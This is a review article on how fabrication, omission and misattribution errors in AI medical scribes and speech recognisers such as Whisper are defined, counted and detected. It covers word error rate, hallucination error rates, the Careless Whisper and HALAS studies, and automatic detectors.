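# Measuring fabricated content in AI transcripts and summaries of conversations

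## How a conversation becomes a transcript and a summary, and where errors enter

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Related software takes meeting minutes and drafts police reports and social workers' case notes. Usually, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words, condenses that text into a document for a person to check. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, partly because doctors have adopted the tools so quickly. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts their use at about 30% of physician practices, and cites one health system where more than 7,000 physicians had used them in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months.

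The drafts include things nobody said. They also leave out some of what people did say, change its meaning or credit it to the wrong person. Researchers count these errors in different ways and publish very different rates. An example small enough to score by hand makes the counting easier to follow.

### An invented consultation

A patient brings an adult daughter to a doctor's appointment. The patient says "I take ten milligrams of lisinopril and I have no chest pain" (lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug) and reports no allergies. The daughter says of herself, "I had bowel cancer at forty". The doctor plans to book an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and asks for a same-day call if the dizziness worsens. Nobody examines the patient's chest. The scribe then produces a note with six statements.

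| Established in the conversation | In the AI note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient takes lisinopril 10 mg | Lisinopril 10 mg | Correct |
| Patient has no chest pain | No chest pain | Correct |
| Patient has no allergies | No allergies | Correct |
| Daughter had bowel cancer at forty | Bowel cancer in the patient's own history | Speaker misattribution |
| Doctor will book an ECG | ECG done | Distortion |
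| Patient should call the same day if dizziness worsens | (nothing) | Omission |
| (nothing) | Chest clear on examination | Fabricated content |

*Fabricated content*, which much of the literature calls hallucination, is text in a transcript or summary that nothing in the conversation supports. An *omission* is something established in the conversation that the summary should include but doesn't. A *distortion* is a statement that has a source in the conversation but changes its meaning, such as a wrong dose, a denied symptom listed as present, or a plan listed as already carried out. *Speaker misattribution* is crediting words or facts to the wrong person.

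The borders between these categories are unclear. Someone could argue that a completed ECG is an invented event and belongs under fabrication. People can also disagree about what a note "should have recorded", since a note, unlike a transcript, leaves some things out. The *review standard* is the rule that a human or machine reviewer follows to settle such cases. Classification schemes also differ. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, sort errors into omissions, additions, wrong output and misplaced text, which puts the ECG and the bowel cancer in the same class. Their scheme could not classify one case, in which a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but two products recorded the splint as applied.

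### From sound to signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes five steps. A microphone captures the speech, a recogniser produces a transcript with speaker labels, a language model drafts the note, the clinician reviews it, and the approved text goes into the patient's record.

The first stage, audio capture, misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as a nod, a wince, or a swelling the doctor sees but does not mention. It also picks up voices from the corridor. Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that later stages each work only on the output of the stage before, so they cannot recover what capture missed.

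Speech recognition then computes which words best fit the sound, given the patterns in its training speech and text. Where people mumble or talk over each other, several word sequences may fit about equally well, and mistakes are hard to spot because the output usually looks like sensible language. Topaz and colleagues recall an older recogniser that produced "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. O'Kane and colleagues describe an orthodontic instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day that was transcribed as at least ten minutes. Recognisers also tend to drop or garble small sounds such as "mm-hm", which in a consultation may be the patient's only answer to a question.

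*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) compared transcripts from Google's NotebookLM with careful manual ones for twelve consultations between medical students and actors playing a patient. On average, the software got wrong or left out about 73 of a consultation's 2,226 words (3.3%) and added another nine. Only about 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms accounted for 42% of those, and "lisinopril" was among the words the software got wrong. Telling the model in advance which medical terms to expect made no difference.

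Speaker labelling, or *diarization*, is working out who spoke each part of a recording. The software groups stretches that sound like the same voice and assigns each group a role, such as clinician or patient. If a patient's daughter says "I had bowel cancer at forty" and the software labels her as the patient, the transcript records the cancer as the patient's, even though every word was recognised correctly. Kuhn warns of this slip from family history to personal history, and of a clinician's question turning into something the patient reported. In Nolan and Burke's recordings, the software assigned 2.2% of words to the wrong speaker, and 6.6% in the worst consultation, with only two people in the room. A third voice makes the task harder. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, argue that Indian consultations, where relatives routinely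 speak for the patient, carry a higher risk of misattribution because developers trained most recognisers on two-person Western consultations, but they do not measure how much higher the risk is.

The language model then receives the transcript, instructions about the format of the note and, in some products, parts of the patient's existing record. It selects, shortens and rearranges. Every error in the invented note can arise here even from a perfect transcript, and Fox and colleagues found a close relative of each when they ran 142 recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes:

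- In ten consultations held by telephone, two of the products produced notes with examination findings. In one of them the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible.
- An ECG that reception had still to arrange appeared as performed in clinic that day. Plans written up as completed tests turned up in eleven consultations and in the notes of all three products.
- A cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother moved to the patient's mother. All the findings of this type came from a single consultation and a single product, so the example shows that the error happens and gives no idea how often.
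- A clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason for urgent contact, and the note attached it to the routine booking instruction.

Fox and colleagues counted an error only if it survived review by AI models instructed to refute it wherever they had a defensible argument, so the errors they counted are fairly likely to be real. The products they studied had no access to a patient record, which products in real deployments often have.

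Finally, the clinician corrects the draft and signs it. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of dictated notes in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictated notes are easier to check, though, because the doctor has just composed the text. O'Kane and colleagues also worry that a fluent draft gets less scrutiny than a rough one. A doctor will strike out "chest clear on examination" only if they remember that they didn't examine this patient. Restoring the same-day call is harder, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. Clinicians' audits usually find that omissions are the most common error. Some products delete the recording and the transcript once the note exists, which protects privacy but means that nobody can later check the note against the conversation.

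### How an early error reaches the note

Noise experiments show most directly how poor audio causes errors. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed background noise into the audio of 272 acted consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same recogniser and language model, so any new error in the output came from the noise. Some of the changes were tiny. When a patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", the recogniser dropped the "don't", which reversed the meaning. Three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps, and "the last two hours" of intense pain became two days. In another noisy version, the transcript of a patient with a sore ankle gained a question about blood in the stool and a mention of the diabetes drug metformin.

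Mild steady noise raised the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words against a correct transcript, only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of outputs graded unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. For every hundred additional word errors, the output gained about 273 new factual errors. An LLM judge (a language model that compares a text with its source and reports errors) did the grading, using a list of facts that physicians had checked. The exact percentages depend on that judge, but the examples make the increase plausible.

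A better language model may not reduce the damage from speech recognition errors. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of spoken questions in synthesised Korean speech, swapping one language model for another changed how many questions were answered correctly overall. The damage from recognition errors stayed about the same because the information was lost before the text reached the language model.

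Jiang and colleagues made the language model support each safety-relevant entry with a word-for-word quotation from the transcript, and deleted entries whose quotation did not match. Under the loudest steady noise, this lowered the unsafe share from 40.4% to 33.5%. The filter can remove what the language model invents, but it cannot remove the rash, because the faulty transcript supports it. Any check that treats the machine transcript as its source will miss errors of this kind.

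### Systems that skip the transcript

Some newer systems write the note directly from the audio, without a separate transcription step. Commercial scribes typically still produce a transcript, so most of the evidence on the direct route comes from research systems and general-purpose models. In *DASHA* (2026), a study of Indian consultations that mix languages, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.6 when extracting medical conditions from the audio, against 34.9 for the best transcript-based pipeline, on a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Giving Gemini the transcript as well did not improve the result.

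In *The Beyond Transcription Challenge*, Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues (2026) asked nine teams to produce notes from audio with no intermediate text. One team, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), measured the overlap between the medical terms in its notes and those in a reference note. In *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio*, it reports scores of 0.41 for a small model and 0.52 for a large one, while transcript-based pipelines scored at most 0.29. This comparison favors the direct route because the team had trained its models to raise that score. Overlap of medical terms is also a poor measure of fabrication. When Chun and colleagues had an LLM judge check the same team's entries claim by claim, it marked 18.8% of the small model's claims as hallucinated, against 0.9% of the large model's. The small model's rate was 34.1% on recordings of human actors rather than synthetic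 speech.

Summarizing a recording without first transcribing it removes one step where errors enter, but it also leaves no machine transcript to score or to show where an error entered. Reviewers then have to listen to the recording or obtain a transcript some other way, as Chun and colleagues did for their judge.

### Faithful to the conversation, true of the patient

*Faithfulness*, or factual consistency, means that the conversation supports every statement in the summary, whether or not those statements are true. If the patient in the invented consultation takes 20 mg of lisinopril but misremembers and says 10 mg, "lisinopril 10 mg" is faithful but false. If the doctor listened to the chest without saying anything, "chest clear on examination" might be true, but it would still count as fabricated because nothing in the conversation supports it.

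When a conversation goes through an interpreter, the interpreter's mistakes can end up in an AI scribe's notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five Spanish and English consultations in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, and played them to two scribes. Eleven of the mistakes reached one scribe's notes and twelve reached the other's. When a patient complained in Spanish of an itching throat, the interpreter said "burning", and both notes recorded a burning throat. The notes matched the interpreter's English but were wrong about the patient. One scribe's note did include a child's wheeze that the interpreter had left out, presumably drawn from the Spanish. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether a note should match the original statement or the interpreter's version.

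Evaluators usually have a recording or transcript but no independent access to the patient, so they mostly measure faithfulness. Its counterpart is *coverage*, the share of facts established in the conversation that the summary records correctly.

### Five statistics

*Precision* is the share of a system's output that is right, and *recall* is the share of what it should have produced that it did produce. The invented note contains six statements, three of them right, so its precision is 3/6. The conversation established six facts and the note has three of them correctly, so its recall, here the same as coverage, is also 3/6. A reviewer who counted the dizziness itself as a seventh fact would get a recall of 3/7.

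Precision and recall also describe error detectors, where a flag is right if the flagged statement is wrong. Suppose an automatic checker flags the chest examination, the bowel cancer, the ECG and, mistakenly, "no allergies". Its precision is 3/4. Its recall is 3/3 because it caught all three wrong statements, but it missed the note's fourth error, the omitted phone call, because it checks only the statements in the note. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound statements that the checker flags, here 1/3.

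Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If one statement in a hundred is wrong, a checker that catches every error but wrongly flags 5% of correct statements will flag about six statements per hundred, and about five of those flags will be mistaken.

*Chance-corrected agreement*, usually Cohen's kappa, measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two AI reviewers that Fox and colleagues used gave the same verdict on 86.2% of 5,898 suspected errors. Both rejected most of the suspected errors, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance alone. Kappa was 0.44, which Fox and colleagues call moderate.

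Many detectors give each statement a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The *area under the ROC curve* sums up this trade-off in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

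## Word error rate and the detection of invented speech in transcripts

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for speech recognisers. A program lines up the machine transcript with a reference transcript, which people have made or corrected, and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would turn one into the other. Each change is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). If the reference has N words, then

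WER = (S + D + I) / N

Zero means that the two texts match. The score can go above 100%, because extra words count as errors without adding to N.

In the invented consultation, the patient says "I take ten milligrams of lisinopril and I have no chest pain", which is 12 words long. Four faulty versions of this sentence would score as follows.

| Machine transcript | Word errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
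| Leaves out "of" | 1 deletion | 8.3% |
| Leaves out "no" | 1 deletion | 8.3% |
| Has "10 mg" for "ten milligrams" | 2 substitutions | 16.7% |
| Adds "and I also take warfarin" | 5 insertions | 41.7% |

Omitting "of" does no harm, while omitting "no" wrongly records that the patient has chest pain, yet each counts as one error in twelve words. The version with "10 mg" is accurate, but its WER is twice as high as that of either omission. The last version adds five invented words that record the patient as being on a blood thinner. They add 42 points to the WER of this sentence but would add only 0.4 points in a consultation of 1,200 words, about as much as all the extra words in Nolan and Burke's average transcript.

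The number of insertions is a poor measure of fabricated content. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed et al., 2025) gives an example in which someone said "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, wrote "Thank you." Nothing in the recording supports that output, but the fewest edits that turn the three spoken words into those two are two substitutions and a deletion, so no insertions are counted. Conversely, a recogniser that transcribes every "um" accumulates insertions if the reference transcript leaves them out, even though it has invented nothing.

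### Cleaning the texts before the count

Before counting errors, evaluators usually lowercase both texts and remove punctuation. Some also convert numbers, abbreviations and spellings to a common form. This step, called text normalisation, would stop the "10 mg" version above from being counted as an error, but it can also introduce errors. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, ran correct transcripts through the English normaliser that OpenAI published with Whisper. It turned "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" and "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", giving a WER of 66%. It also turned a spoken list in the reference, "one hundred, two, one, one", into the single number 10211, giving a WER of 400%.

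Those examples are hand-picked oddities. The effect is smaller on ordinary speech, but it can still be larger than the differences between competing products. Kacprzak and Fraś compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers in digits and one with numbers in words, and got a WER of 2.2% between them. The difference disappeared once they normalised both. Number formats can also reverse a ranking. On English speeches from the European Parliament, Whisper had a WER of 8.46% with its default settings and 8.38% when prompted to spell numbers out, so prompting seemed to help slightly. With numbers normalised on both sides, the default version did better, at 7.87% against 8.36%.

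Punctuation has similar effects. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) used speech recognisers to compare noise-removal software. Counting punctuation changed the ranking of the software in 18.6% of samples for one recogniser and 16.6% for another, because neither recogniser produces punctuation.

Evaluators must also choose what the reference should contain. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of one person reading 106 prepared English messages aloud. The reader departed from the script in 85 of them, adding, dropping or changing 4.2% of the words, so the study has two references, the script and what the reader said. Measured against the script, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a WER of 6.9% when it wrote down every word and 3.9% in a mode that removes fillers and false starts. That mode suits someone dictating an email, but a single WER figure doesn't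 show whether it suits a medical record, where a patient's hesitation or self-correction over a dose might matter.

Reference transcripts also contain plain mistakes. Artificial Analysis reissued its accuracy benchmark as *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), with cleaned reference transcripts for two widely used collections of recordings, parliamentary speeches and company earnings calls. Another remedy is to accept several valid versions of each phrase. When *asr_eval* (2026) did this for a Russian test set, an apparent improvement of about 3% in a Whisper model's WER after extra training fell to zero. The model seems to have learned the transcribers' conventions without recognising speech any better.

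### Recognisers with the same score and different faults

Companies still sell speech recognisers on headline accuracy. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) begins by citing the model's first place across 60 languages on FLEURS, a benchmark of people reading sentences aloud. A model with a good average on read speech can behave very differently on other audio.

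Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven live transcription systems in October and November 2026. On English read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had a word error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. When the reader whispered, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's only to 8.8%. Almost all of the difference came from missing words, with Zoom leaving out 28% of what the reader whispered and OpenAI's system 1%. The exact figures mean little because the test had only one reader, but a second test on recordings of 107 speakers gave the same pattern. The four systems that had dropped whispered words in the first test left out between 7% and 31% of them in the second, and six others left out under 2%. If a patient lowers their voice to mention something embarrassing, the first group is more likely to leave it out of the transcript.

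Splitting WER into substitutions, deletions and insertions reveals some invented speech. In *Too Good to Be True*, Whisper models made the fewest deletions of the recognisers tested but the most insertions in loud noise. Since insertions are not the same as fabrications, Atwany and colleagues introduced a separate measure, the *hallucination error rate*, which is the share of recordings whose machine transcript contains a fabrication. They gave GPT-4o mini the reference and machine transcripts of each recording and asked it to classify the machine transcript as containing a fabrication, another kind of error or no error. They applied the measure to 20 recognisers and a range of speech, including PriMock57, a set of mock medical consultations.

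| Recogniser, on mock consultations | WER | Hallucination error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large v3 | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 25.5% | 22.8% |
| wav2vec2 | 47.9% | 13.7% |

Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes audio as input, made about half as many word errors as wav2vec2, an older design that doesn't use a language model to produce the text, but it fabricated more often. A buyer who compared only their word error rates would therefore choose the model that fabricates more.

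The measure depends on the reliability of the judge, which is modest. On 500 outputs, most of them very bad transcripts, two people agreed with each other 71% of the time and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person 60% of the time, with no correction for chance. Even so, the judge's errors probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. The judge did much better than a set of fixed rules that Atwany and colleagues also tested, taken from Frieske and Shi (2024), *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*. The rules use thresholds on three automatic scores to find output that is fluent but distant in meaning from the reference, and they had no measurable agreement with the human annotators.

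### Other ways to score a transcript

Several variants of WER correct particular faults. *Match error rate* divides the errors by the number of aligned positions, including insertions, so it cannot exceed 100%. *Word information lost* is one minus the product of the share of reference words that the recogniser got right and the share of its output that is right. *Character error rate* counts errors by letter, so a near miss adds less to the score than a completely wrong word. The choice of metric can change the score greatly. On the same recordings, one Assamese recogniser from *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (Das, Laskar and colleagues, 2026) had a word error rate of 43%, a character error rate of 13% and a word information loss of 65%.

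*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures against people's judgements of English transcripts and recommends using character error rate together with a measure of distance in meaning. The lisinopril sentence shows why the measure of meaning is necessary. Dropping either "of" or "no", with its space, removes 3 of the sentence's 60 characters, so both omissions give the same character error rate. Match error rate and word information lost are also the same for both.

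Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, replaced the single number with four, a scheme they named SHALLOW:

- The lexical score is a weighted WER, normally 0.5 times the insertion rate plus 0.3 times the substitution rate plus 0.2 times the deletion rate.
- The phonetic score measures how different the two texts sound, by comparing simplified phonetic spellings.
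- The morphological score covers grammar, spelling and sentence structure.
- The semantic score compares meaning, a quarter of it over short runs of words and three quarters over the whole sentence. It includes a model that classifies the two sentences as agreeing, unrelated or contradictory.

One of their medical examples has the same fault as the lost "no". A recogniser turned "i can not rotate my neck" into "i can rotate my neck", which gives a WER of 17%, a lexical score of only 3.3 out of 100 and a semantic score of 60.8. When "i cant breathe" was transcribed as "i can not breathe", the WER was 67% and the semantic score 11.2. The semantic score ranks the first error as worse, as a doctor would, while WER ranks the second as worse.

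SHALLOW is less good at measuring invented speech, the job its title suggests. Its semantic score is nearly as high for "is my cat infected or just healing" as for the neck example, although the recogniser only misheard "cut" as "cat" and invented no statement. The lexical score mixes fabrication with omission. The designers set the weights by judgement, and they tested whether the scheme could tell error types apart on 1,050 sentence pairs that a language model had written for the purpose. The four scores also rise and fall together where the WER is between 10% and 30%, with rank correlations above 0.8, and diverge only on worse transcripts. On fairly clear recordings, SHALLOW may therefore add little to WER as a measure of a whole system, although it still helps with single sentences.

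### The first large count of invented speech

Much of the concern about invented speech goes back to *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues. In April and May 2023, they sent 13,140 recorded segments to OpenAI's Whisper service. The segments averaged about ten seconds and came from interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak.

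For the paper "Careless Whisper", researchers transcribed each segment twice, some days or weeks apart, to find possible fabrications without listening to everything. Words that a person had really spoken tended to come out the same both times, while invented text tended to change. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript went on to a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the May transcript to sticks dipped in egg wash. A program picked out segments where the two versions differed by several words and the output was longer than the reference transcript, and people reviewed those by hand.

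The review confirmed fabrication in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these transcripts contained content that Koenecke and colleagues classed as explicitly harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as web addresses or messages thanking viewers, in 8%. In one case, a speaker described a boy with an umbrella, and the transcript included an invented passage about the boy killing people.

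The method probably undercounts, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, because it misses any invention that came out identically twice. It would also miss "Thank you" in place of "ripped ocean jumper", since that output is shorter than the speech. A low rate per segment can still mean that many recordings contain an invention. A 20-minute recording contains 120 ten-second segments, and if each had a 1.4% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others, about four recordings in five would contain at least one. Inventions probably cluster in bad recordings, which would lower that share.

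Fabrication was more common for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7% of segments compared with 1.2% for the control group. The most likely reason is that they pause more: on average, 41% of an aphasic speaker's segment contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a regression, the share of silence and the number of words both predicted fabrication, and aphasia itself was only weakly associated with it after controlling for them.

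Koenecke and colleagues offered two explanations. Whisper works partly like a language model, so it may continue with plausible text when the audio provides little information. Its training data would then explain why the inventions include phrases common in online videos, such as "thanks for watching" and appeals to subscribe. Later research has pursued the first explanation. *MondegreensEval* contains 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly identical but mean different things, and is designed to isolate cases where a recogniser's learned language patterns override weak audio.

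They also suggested that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the 187 segments. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen those segments for Whisper's failures, and other systems may fail on different ones. By December 2023 Whisper failed on only 12 of the 187, and on a random sample of 250 segments it produced one new invention. The 1.4% rate therefore describes the service as it was in spring 2023.

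### What recognisers produce when nobody speaks

Fabrication is easy to count in recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran several versions of Whisper, by far the most popular freely available speech recogniser, on 1,810 such clips. The large v3 version, which has about 4.6 million downloads a month, produced words on 61.9% of clips of room tone, 97% of clips of music and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures become 100%. Zolkepli says such choices change published rates more than tenfold, but in his own table they change the figures by less than a factor of two.

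How often this happens in real recordings depends on the recordings. Zolkepli also searched existing collections for two signs of failure that need no human reference: the same fragment repeated six times or more, and words in places where a speech detector found no speech. Among 8,000 clips from each collection, the search found:

| Collection | Share of clips with a sign of failure |
|---|---|
| YouTube audio with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
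| Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
| Company earnings calls | 0.39% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| Curated read speech | 0.01% |

Consultations are probably more like the meetings than the read speech, because people talk freely at some distance from the microphone, but this comparison did not include them. The search would miss a plausible invented phrase in the middle of real speech, so the figures are low estimates even for the collections it covers.

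Counting only fabrications also gives a perfect score to a recogniser that produces nothing. One version of Whisper, which its developers trained on extra non-speech audio to make it produce less text, cut the fabrication rate on room tone from 61.9% to 16.7%. But it recognised only 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the ordinary large v3, and it deleted 58% of clips containing repeated speech. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and recordings where someone does say "thank you for watching". The best result had a 2.4% fabrication rate on room tone and recognised 82.7% of spoken phrases, but it still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

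The most common remedy for invented speech, a *voice activity detector* that discards silence before the audio reaches the recogniser, can also discard real speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put one in front of Whisper, its word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4% because the detector treated much of the whispering as silence. An evaluation that reported only inventions would have shown an improvement or no change.

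### Invented speech in real conversation

Tests on silence don't show how often a recogniser inserts invented phrases when transcribing speech, so people have to listen to the recordings to measure this. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) published the first collection of human-labelled fabrications from several recognisers on unaltered recordings in *HALAS*. They transcribed 57,390 segments (119 hours) of English-language earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries, using seven recognisers that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in June 2025. Four were versions of Whisper and three were Nvidia models.

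Having people check all seven transcripts of every segment would have cost too much, so the team selected the segments whose transcripts differed most from each other, on the theory that these were the hardest. Ten paid annotators then listened to each selected segment and marked any part of a transcript that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the sound. By this standard, transcribing "the sky" as "this guy" is a mishearing and doesn't count, but transcribing a cough as "thank you" does. Two people annotated each segment and a third settled differences. The first two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.87). The annotators worked from the audio rather than the existing reference transcripts, which they often found to be wrong. The team left out segments that had no speech, had several people talking at once, or were mostly in another language, which removes much of what makes a family consultation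 difficult to transcribe.

The final collection has 3,611 segments. Depending on the recogniser, between 21.4% and 43.8% of transcripts contained a fabrication, with an average of 30.9%. Barański and colleagues stress that these rates are not what a user would encounter, because they chose difficult segments. The rate also depended on the make-up of the selection. It was 22.6% in the segments reserved for testing detectors, which had to be longer than a second and have at least three words, and 33.6% in the rest.

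Annotators marked 858 transcripts by Whisper large v3 as containing fabrications. That is 1.5% of all 57,390 segments, and the true rate is probably higher, because this figure assumes that no segment outside the selection contained a fabrication. Zolkepli's search of the same source of earnings calls found signs of failure in 0.39%. Two careful studies of one kind of recording thus give rates of 0.39%, at least 1.5% and 23.8%, depending on the definition and the choice of segments.

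Three further results bear on how to measure fabrication:

- Some transcripts with a fabrication had a WER as low as 6.25%, which is what one wrong word in sixteen gives. The spread of WER for transcripts with and without fabrications overlapped heavily.
- No single automatic measure separated the two groups well. Character error rate and a measure of similarity in meaning did best across the seven recognisers, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.81.
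- On average, 55% of a recogniser's inventions came from its own ten commonest phrases, and 75% from its thirty commonest. "You", "okay", "thank you" and "good" were on the lists of all seven.

WER also ranked the recognisers differently from fabrication rate. CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, fabricated least often but had a WER of 41.1%, against 31.5% for Whisper large v3. Nvidia's Canary-1B-Flash had the worst WER, 110.5%, but a fabrication rate slightly below average. Much of its WER probably came from loops, in which it repeated the same words, since a single loop can add hundreds of insertions.

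Most people would consider an invented "okay" harmless. To see how many inventions were harmless, Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade their severity. Even for the three recognisers with the mildest inventions, it graded more than a quarter as severe, meaning that they contradicted or altered the meaning. The grades come from a language model reading text and aren't specific to medicine. In a consultation, an invented "yes" after "any chest pain?" could be the most serious error in the transcript, and "yes" was on the lists of six of the seven recognisers.

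### Detecting fabrication automatically

Labelled recordings make it possible to test detectors. The usual summary of a detector's performance is its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. HALAS and a companion paper, *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), tested most of the main approaches on the same task, which was to find the fabrications of Whisper large v3 in the test segments.

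Speech recognisers invent the same phrases repeatedly, so one can list those phrases and search transcripts for them. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of that text and "thanks for watching" another tenth. From these invented phrases, the researchers removed those that a separate language model judged common in ordinary English and kept the rest as a blacklist. A program then collapses loops of repeated text and deletes any blacklisted phrase.

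On clear speech with noises added around it, removing loops and blacklisted phrases reduced Whisper's WER from 104.8% to 17.1%. A good voice activity detector reduced it to 8.0%, and the two methods together reduced it to 6.5%. The reported rate of remaining fabrications was 0.0%, but only because the study had defined a fabrication as a loop or a phrase on the blacklist. The blacklist omits "Thank you", the most common invention, because deleting it would also delete every genuine "thank you". The most common inventions in the earnings calls are similarly ordinary words. Jasiński and colleagues searched those transcripts for known phrases and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

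A language model can be given the reference, the machine transcript, an explanation of how mishearing differs from fabrication, and a few examples, then asked to answer yes or no on whether the transcript contains fabrication. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 40.7% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 41.6%. GPT-4o mini raised too many false alarms, with a precision of 30%, while Gemini found only 36% of the fabrications. The newer Gemini 3.0 Flash got 49.3% with the same prompt. Adding a list of Whisper's typical inventions raised that to 56.2%, and ten worked examples to 58.7%. Stronger models now exist and would probably do better. Without the reference, the score dropped to 32.8%.

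Jasiński and colleagues trained a small classifier on WER, character error rate, similarity in meaning and other text measures. It scored 62.8%, better than any of the LLMs, and took far less compute to run. It also depended on the reference, and its score fell to 37.7% without one.

A classifier can detect some invented speech from the recogniser's internal state. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece, and at each step every one of the 32 layers in its decoder, the part that produces text, holds a long list of numbers. In HALAS, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples used the numbers from one layer at the moment the transcript ended. Its F1 was 53.1%, or 56.1% with three layers. Jasiński and colleagues used a more elaborate classifier on the numbers from every step, and reported scores of 62% to 66% in different evaluations. This approach needs no reference transcript, so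 it could run while a recogniser is in use. Whisper's own confidence values don't need one either, but their F1 was only 23.6%.

The same signals may help prevent fabrication. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found signs of it in the internal values of the part of Whisper that processes audio. Adjusting those values during transcription cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% for the large v3 version, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

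Models that take in audio and write text give some parts of the recording more weight than others when producing each word, and these attention weights can be read from inside the model. As the model transcribes real speech, the weights move steadily forward through the recording. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) noticed that during a fabrication the weights can return to the start of the recording. They trained a classifier on measurements from each part of the model, which covered how much weight went to the audio compared with the text already written, how similar the weights were from one word to the next, and how spread out they were.

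On parliamentary speeches transcribed by Voxtral-3B, the best version of the classifier had an F1 of 0.64, against 0.42 for a baseline that uses the model's own uncertainty. On noisy telephone conversations, the classifier did worse than that kind of baseline. With Qwen2-Audio, it flagged between 67% and 79% of the telephone sentences, although the labels marked only about 21% as fabricated. The labels are also doubtful. Waldendorf and colleagues had people annotate 1,950 transcripts, then labelled the rest by adding WER to SHALLOW's semantic score and applying a cut-off. That rule was right 98% of the time when it marked a fabrication, but it found only 44% of the fabrications that people had marked. A fabrication in an otherwise accurate transcript is the most likely to fall below a cut-off that includes WER, so the classifier learned mainly from blatant cases.

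| Detector, on Whisper large v3 and HALAS test segments | Needs a reference transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text measures without a reference | No | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 40.7% |
| Decoder state, one layer | No | 53.1% |
| Decoder state, three layers | No | 56.1% |
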